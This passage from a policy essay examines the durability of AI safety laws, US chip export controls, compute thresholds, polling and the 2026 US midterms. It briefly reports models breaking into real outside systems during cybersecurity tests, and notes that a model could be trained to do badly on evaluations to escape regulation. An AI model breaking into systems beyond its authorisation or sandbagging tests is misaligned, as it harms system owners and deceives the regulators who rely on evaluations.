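Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, and a disciplined majority party faces few veto points in Britain, so neither electoral danger nor obstruction explains the delay well. Like Thatcher's dropped pension plan, Britain's failure to legislate supports Jacobs's argument that electoral safety is not enough. Not legislating also did the government very little political harm, because nobody had to vote against AI safety, whereas a repeal would have required a debate and a recorded vote.

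### Surviving on paper

So far, statutes have lasted longer than executive orders. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, while no legislature has repealed a frontier safety statute. But the order ended after the presidency changed parties, and no statute has yet been through a similar change. The governor who signed California's SB 53, for example, remains in office until January 2027.

The sample is also tiny. By early December 2026, about 14 months had passed since Newsom signed SB 53, almost 12 since Hochul signed the RAISE Act and about five since Illinois enacted SB 315, for a combined total of roughly two and a half years. If each law had a 30% risk of repeal every year, the chance that all three would have survived this long would still be about 40%. A 30% annual risk was high enough to make the rule in the earlier worked example not worth adopting. So the record is not yet enough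 to show whether these laws will last. The better reason to expect statutes to outlast executive orders is that a legislature has to pass a repeal, while a president can revoke an order alone.

Cheap duties have also done better than costly ones, but nobody has really tested a costly frontier law, because governors removed the expensive provisions beforehand. The remaining laws mostly require developers to publish plans that the leading companies were already publishing. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that democracies would sustain audits with real consequences, and even weaker evidence that they would sustain a limit on training or a halt.

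Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Fortune (2026) called the dispute a possible first test of the law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. According to Johnston, as quoted in Fortune, a company may adopt almost any safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

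Bullock writes that Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones plan that describes its precautions in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, accusing it of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). States sued companies for deception long before any state had an AI law, so the suit doesn't by itself prove that SB 53 is effective. Still, a company that has published a safety plan is easier to accuse of misleading people about safety.

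Audits could reveal much more than published plans do, but Illinois has given its auditors a reason to be lenient. The companies they audit will choose and pay them, and may drop an auditor who causes trouble. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and it gives no state agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding, restrained only by the distant possibility of a lawsuit if something goes wrong.

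## The record of chip controls and compute limits

The AI safety laws that have lasted so far cost developers very little. US export controls on AI chips have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, yet the Biden and Trump administrations have both kept them. The controls have lasted just over four years, and no democracy has sustained a costlier AI restriction for that long. Governments have repeatedly tightened, loosened or dropped particular rules, but the main requirement has survived.

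### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell China the chips that train large AI models, and said it would normally refuse one. The rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, soon made versions for China that calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly.

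BIS closed this gap a year later by changing its definition of a restricted chip. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, BIS also began to require a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that fell just outside the new definition.

The Biden administration issued its last and broadest chip rule, the *AI diffusion rule*, in January 2025. It would have let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China shut out. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while rewarding buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most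 of it. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The older licence requirement, in place since November 2023, stayed in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that a Chinese company's data centre outside China still needed a licence for restricted chips. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in May 2026.

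Policy on individual chips changed faster. In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. The administration promised in July to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

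Sellers must certify that American buyers have enough chips and must arrange independent testing in the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* notes. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

### Rented chips and the defence bill

Chinese companies could still use foreign data centres to rent chips they could not legally buy. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, Introl reports, but BIS acted only in November. By then there was a scandal over ties between Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry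 and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that people had long expected it, and the House vote came months earlier. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

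The rule requires a licence for restricted chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each. The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. It formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule.

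Congress may soon write some of the controls into law. In July 2026, legislators added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

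They seem to have failed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include three such measures in the final defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban will probably become law. A president could not then trade those chips away by changing a regulation. But if the ban lasts only the minimum, it will expire in mid-2028 without its opponents having to repeal it.

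### Who lost the sales

Nvidia's accounts show the cost most clearly for the H20. In the quarter when the licence requirement began, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered for China and couldn't easily sell elsewhere, and left another $2.5 billion of orders unshipped. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter. AMD wrote off about $800 million. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

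The cost of the controls as a whole is harder to estimate because Nvidia's sales to China grew under them, from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. Over the same period, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13%. If that share had stayed at 21% and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $13 billion more in the later year. This estimate is probably too high, since Nvidia could not make enough of its best chips to meet demand and sold other customers many of the chips that China would have bought.

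Nvidia's shareholders therefore lost a lot of money in absolute terms, while the company's total revenue grew almost fivefold in two years. They may lose more later if Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei use the protected market to catch up. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in stressing the damage, but at least a steep fall is plausible, because Beijing was also pressing Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

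The controls also hurt Chinese AI developers. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the best, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem than money. American developers may have benefited, because Chinese rivals were no longer bidding against them for scarce chips. Hardly any American voters saw prices rise, so the controls carried little electoral risk from the start.

### Why the main requirement survived

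Rivalry with China is probably the main reason the chip controls have lasted. Legislators can support them to weaken China's army, to protect an American lead in AI or to slow a dangerous technology, without agreeing on which goal matters. The parts that governments have dropped or loosened fit this explanation fairly well too. The diffusion rule restricted friendly countries, which complained, and the H20 and H200 were not Nvidia's best chips when the Trump administration allowed their sale to China.

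The rules changed so often because BIS can tighten them, suspend them or grant exceptions without a vote in Congress. This discretion made the controls easy to weaken, but it also let officials respond each time Nvidia designed a chip around the limits. BIS shares the discretion with others in the executive branch. According to its announcement of the November rule (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

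**Lobbying by chipmakers** won concessions but not repeal. Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule and wanted to sell both the H20 and the H200, and it got its way each time. It is one of the world's most valuable companies and the kind of organised group that Jacobs expects to resist a cost. But its other customers made that cost much easier to bear, so it had less reason to fight for full repeal than a firm whose whole market was disappearing.

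**Bargaining with Beijing** gave the government reasons both to keep the controls and to relax them. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to China to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need. That autumn, the United States suspended a separate export rule for a year as part of a wider truce. A government that hopes to trade its controls for concessions will not give them all up at once, but it can always be tempted to relax another one, especially when it also takes a share of the sales revenue.

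One history can't show how much each of these causes mattered. Nvidia was lobbying for the H20 while American and Chinese officials were negotiating, so either the lobbying or the negotiations could have produced the July reversal. Rivalry best explains why the reversals stopped where they did, because lobbying and bargaining both pushed towards selling China more. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

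The controls have remained in force but have been less successful at keeping chips out of China. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any (EconoTimes, *Jensen Huang Acknowledges Affair as Senate Examines U.S. Export Controls*, 2026). Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, thinks soft controls matter more than the personal scandal. But PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that the scandal has renewed debate over whether the government is doing enough, which fits Jacobs's point about conspicuous failures.

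### A restriction on a rival

BIS justified the November rule on American national security grounds and did not mention accidents or models that escape human control in its announcement. Although the chip controls have been expensive, their survival is therefore weak evidence that a democracy would keep limits meant to prevent such accidents.

Chip controls have succeeded mainly because legislators want to stay ahead of China, and that motive would probably work against a domestic compute limit. A senator who holds it has reason to vote both for denying China chips and against capping what American developers can train. The two policies would also hurt different companies. Nvidia could sell its chips to other buyers, but a developer under a domestic cap could not get around the cap by finding another customer.

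The diffusion rule came closer to a safety policy than any of the other chip controls, because it made access to chips depend on safety and security conditions, even for countries that were not rivals. It was also the control that the government abandoned most completely. This suggests that support for the controls drops when the buyer isn't an adversary, but it is only one case, and the rule had other problems, including its complexity and its effect on allies.

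The chip controls may be most useful to safety policy as training for officials, who have spent four years learning to classify chips, check buyers and look for smugglers. They would need those skills to enforce any limit on computation.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

The November rule sets its limit in chips, so the amount of training it allows can be estimated. About 760 H200s running at 40% of maximum speed for a year would perform roughly 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could rent that much computing power without triggering the rule, and the model it could build would depend on how efficiently it trained.

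Developers need much less computation each year to train a model to the same level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale of ability and used it to estimate that this training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold.

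Suppose a government wants to stop anyone from training a model more capable than 10^26 operations can produce today. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, developers can reach that capability with 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25, operations after one year and 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, after two. The table also shows the cost of such a training run, assuming it starts at $100 million and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation every year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify* gives for hardware.

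| Years from now | Limit needed, threefold improvement | Limit needed, sixfold improvement | Cost of a run at the sixfold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $13 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.2 million |

A limit of 10^26 operations affects a few very rich companies. By the third year, the limit would have to cover start-ups, universities and hospitals with research budgets. Each cut creates new opponents and needs a new decision. If each of the three cuts has an 80% chance of passing on time, the chance that all three do is only about half. California's law, which also uses 10^26, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definitions covering frontier developers (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier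 AI Act*), but the department's recommendations don't change the law.

Opponents of the limit don't have to repeal it to weaken it. If it stays at 10^26 operations for two years, a developer using slightly less than that could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

Small developers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. The limit could then fall more slowly and still keep small developers from reaching the forbidden level. But this difference would not hold back a large company training just below 10^26 operations, which would get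 the full improvement.

A given ability may also become less dangerous with time. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model can find, an equally capable model can do less damage. The government might then let the limit fall more slowly, but it would be relying on defences to improve as fast as training does. Defences against an engineered epidemic take much longer to build than a software patch.

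The threshold already misses capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of the company's training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders had expected the threshold to cover more models each year. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited the research group Epoch AI's forecast of about ten models at or above 10^26 by 2026.

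*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If so, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the most powerful models, but probably not later models that match them.

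### Other places to draw the line

A law could name the dangerous ability itself, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and cover any model that has it. Better training methods would not weaken this threshold. But officials can test a model's ability only after a developer has trained it, so a limit on training would have to rely on forecasts of that ability. Ability is also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR. Ho and colleagues note that most tests stop being useful within years or even months because models score near the maximum. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

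Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, this loss reflects improvements in efficiency. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore keep making a model more useful, and more dangerous, without changing its pretraining loss.

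Another option is to regulate companies by size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for about 15 months of improvement at a sixfold yearly rate, and the financial test exempts universities and start-ups. Regulators can also easily check a company's size from its accounts. The weakness is that dangerous models get cheaper to train. In the example above, the cost of a training run falls from $100 million to $1.6 million in two years, and the rule would not cover a company that can afford only the cheaper run.

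Dean and Larsen suggest limiting the share of its computation that a company uses to make models more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66% to 20%, which leaves more for serving customers and for safety research. The limit would restrict the search for better training methods as well as training itself. But if the company's total computation then grew 3.3-fold, it would be using as much computation to make models more capable as before, so a percentage limit would also need a fixed ceiling.

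Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition can separate it perfectly from other work, and they would rather restrict too much than too little. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but nobody has tested such an audit on a company that was trying to deceive the auditors. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computation and how much of its research is led by AI, and it plans to let outside evaluators check the figures (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

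The European Union already combines a numerical threshold with official judgement. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, and it can change the threshold without a new act. These powers are the most direct way to avoid repeated votes, but they also give companies a continuing reason to lobby the Commission, much as Nvidia lobbied the officials who could change the rules on its chips.

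## Polls, ballot measures and the 2026 US elections

Chip controls carried little electoral risk because they harmed hardly any American voters. Limits on what American companies may build could be riskier, since they might reduce jobs and growth or deny voters better products. Opinion polls and the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 give some indication of whether a politician can safely propose such limits.

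### Polls that leave out the price

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the research centre AP-NORC in which 64% of US adults called the pace of AI development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

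In its 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Latin American governments may therefore face less public demand for restrictions than European ones.

None of these questions measured what people would give up. AP-NORC came closer by asking how important several goals were for the government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), puts these two priorities at the top. Only about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Rivalry with China, which has done much to keep chip controls in place, seems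 to matter less to the public than to Congress.

But respondents could call every goal important, and most also rated economic growth highly. A halt on frontier models would probably make them choose between growth and control. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters put AI safety ahead of the AI race in earlier Iowa and Ohio polls that set the two against each other, but those polls didn't include a cost either. In the Finnish survey experiment, support fell sharply when a policy came with a large tax increase, so polls that leave out the cost probably overstate how many people would accept an expensive rule.

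### How much AI matters at the polling station

An opinion creates electoral risk only if people vote on it. The economy was the most important issue for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center also found the economy on top in October.

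How important AI appears in a poll depends heavily on how the pollster asks about it. Most of the figures below come from Lundry (2026), *Data Center Doldrums*. The last is from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, quoted in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| Survey | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
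| NBC exit poll | How large a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and then how much | 33% influenced |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Their most important issue | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI, last place |

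The comparison between the two TrueDot halves is the most instructive because the firm divided its 1,952 registered voters at random. Both halves answered in the same week, so the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if a pollster asks how much it mattered, but will say it didn't matter if the pollster offers that answer first.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in low numbers, but Cygnal's number is even lower. Questions about a single top issue understate concern about AI because they miss everyone who ranks it second or third. NBC's exit poll allows a better comparison because it asked about several issues in the same way. In that poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% said the same of the cost of living, and 56% said so of AI and data centres.

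None of these questions measured how many people would switch parties over AI, which is what a nervous politician would most like to know.

### What the ballot measures did

Local votes on data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models, show how people behave. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on 3 November and finds that the side favouring limits won 40. Lundry's tracker of these votes lists 47 measures and 46 wins for that side. Of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all 47, 73% favoured limits.

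By Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 measures against data centres. Five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which covered only large sites. Several Ohio towns set the threshold at 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Three towns in Maine adopted six-month pauses. The other seven measures introduced zoning, required a public vote on certain projects, required financial guarantees from developers who wanted tax breaks, or only recorded opposition.

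Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres. Four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, and about 80% voted against all four although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Seven of the 13 were advisory.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. The ballot text did not mention data centres. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% where the text mentioned them and 64% where it didn't.

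Local officials have also lost office for supporting a data centre. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, voters approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the votes took place largely in towns where opponents had already organised. But where the votes were held can't explain the whole margin against the projects, because 76% of voters in NBC's national exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their community.

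### Power bills, land, jobs or fear of AI

**Power bills** were the most common worry about data centres in TrueDot's poll, where 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their own bill. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter and heard about utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

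**Land and noise** mattered too. Trapnell lists the size of the sites and the noise of cooling systems and generators among voters' complaints.

**Jobs** were an argument both for and against data centres. Data centres bring construction work and property tax, but people in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would take the careers they had just begun. A local ban on data centres does not relieve those fears, which are about AI itself.

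Some of the anger was about political power. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres had. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools and giving billions to data centres.

Fear of AI probably played a smaller part. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Concerns about bills, noise and water can explain the 25-point rise in opposition between the country and the town. Fear of a model that could help someone make a pathogen can't, because such a model is equally dangerous wherever a company trains it.

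Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI still affected how people saw data centres. His argument is compatible with the New Jersey figures, because someone who dislikes AI will put up with less noise from a data centre.

### What the towns gave up

Towns that rejected data centres gave up tax revenue and some jobs but kept their access to AI. Residents of Granville, Ohio, which banned data centres outright, can still use the same chatbots because they run on computers elsewhere. The town gets the whole benefit of its ban, while the burden of scarcer computing is spread across users worldwide.

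A policy investment is nearly the reverse, because the people who pay for it share the benefit with many others. Buchanan's focus groups suggest that many voters saw no cost at all. Some participants were unmoved when a moderator explained that data centres run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Buchanan recalled hearing, "Those all seem to be working pretty fine for me right now."

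The measures could still slow AI development. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Some of that capacity would move to other states or abroad. The restrictions also all apply regardless of whether a data centre is used for dangerous training runs or for streaming films.

A coalition built on concern about power bills may also be easy to divide. If a developer offers to pay for its own power station or to cut residents' bills, some opponents will have no reason to object. Perry, Ohio, has already moved in this direction with a measure, passed with 87% of the vote, that lets a very large data centre seek a tax break if the developer first posts a bond. Such payments would not satisfy opponents who fear losing control of AI, but the TrueDot figures suggest that these opponents are a minority.

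### Whether voters punished the industry

Candidates who attacked data centres did well in the midterms. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes the elections as a resounding defeat for the data-centre construction boom at every level of government. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three centres of construction that Republicans had long controlled. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat by about five points after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio".

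But Democrats gained almost everywhere. By 5 November they had added a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result to a much broader cause, reporting that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Ruddock stresses how badly data centres did, but also warns that one issue rarely decides statewide and national races.

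Texas governor Greg Abbott's defeat fits either account. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits, but he still lost. Voters may have thought the change came too late or been voting about something else.

Exit polls can't settle whether opposition to data centres won votes for Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, and concludes that this opposition benefited Democrats. The same pattern would appear if data centres had changed no votes. Suppose that 52% of voters are Democrats and 48% are Republicans, that everyone votes for their own party, and that 87% of the Democrats and 62% of the Republicans oppose a local data centre, as CBS found. The opponents would then vote Democratic by 60% to 40%. CBS also found that Republicans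 who opposed a local data centre still voted mainly for Republicans.

Another poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants politicians to believe Democrats have this advantage. A month earlier, AP-NORC had found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Both findings may be right, since a voter can trust Democrats to keep a data centre out of their town without trusting them to manage AI.

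Georgia offers somewhat better evidence, because voters there elect the commission that regulates electricity companies. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after data centres' effect on power bills became a central issue. They won a third seat in 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. That contest was closer to a vote on data centres than a race for governor is, but it was mainly a vote on power bills.

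### Two camps with money

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but are barred from coordinating with candidates. These committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave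 Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

Their largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

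The primary was therefore not a defeat for AI safety as a cause. It was also not a clear victory for industry money, because the side that wanted stronger rules spent nearly twice as much and its candidate lost. Leading the Future may still have discouraged other legislators from writing AI laws, if they concluded that doing so would bring millions of dollars in advertising against them. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on this race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

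Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate seat than on any other competitive race in November. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

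The nickname may have helped, but Republicans also lost where AI groups spent little. In Kansas, those groups spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican senator Roger Marshall, and a Democrat won his seat.

The Republicans whom Public First supported in close races fared no better. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign in Alabama, and Marques went on to lose in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. In Colorado, where Public First opposed a Republican incumbent, the Democrat won. A candidate's party predicts these results better than which AI network supported the candidate. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI industry had supported them.

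The two networks spent most of their primary money on competitive races but largely avoided close races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A super PAC can claim an impressive record by supporting clear favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

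Money spent in safe seats can still buy goodwill with people who will write AI laws. The networks' retreat from contested races is also slight evidence about what is electorally safe for politicians. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how far the public had turned against AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If they are right, politicians in close races now risk more from the industry's support than from its opposition.

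### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

Jacobs's theory predicts that a conspicuous failure will make a distant danger easier to see, and there were several such failures in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported a similar case at Meta. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of powerful models evading human control has become a more pressing concern.

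It is hard to say whether the break-ins had much to do with that. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after them, and AP-NORC's 64% is a single reading. The clearest change over time is in Americans' concern about AI's environmental impact, which rose in the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Data center construction is a much likelier cause of that rise, since the break-ins gave people no reason to worry about water or electricity. Construction and fears about jobs may also have raised general unease about AI, which makes the effect of the break-ins even harder to isolate.

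The effect on voters seems to have been small, since candidates campaigned on water, electricity and tax breaks. Most voters probably didn't notice the break-ins, which affected few organisations, but they get a power bill every month. Incidents may have more influence on legislators, who hear from experts and can act without waiting for public opinion. For instance, Illinois passed its audit law shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos.

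### Dislike of AI and willingness to pay for safety

Restricting AI companies looks electorally safe in the United States for now, as long as voters don't pay for it. The costs of requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits fall on a few unpopular firms, and residents expect local bans on data centres to save them money.

A halt on frontier models would at first resemble the local bans, because people would keep the services they already had. Later, though, they would go without the medicines and products that better models might have brought, and opponents would blame the halt for every lost job in the industry. Dislike of AI would help a government adopt such a policy, but no vote in 2026 tested whether the policy would survive several years of that opposition.

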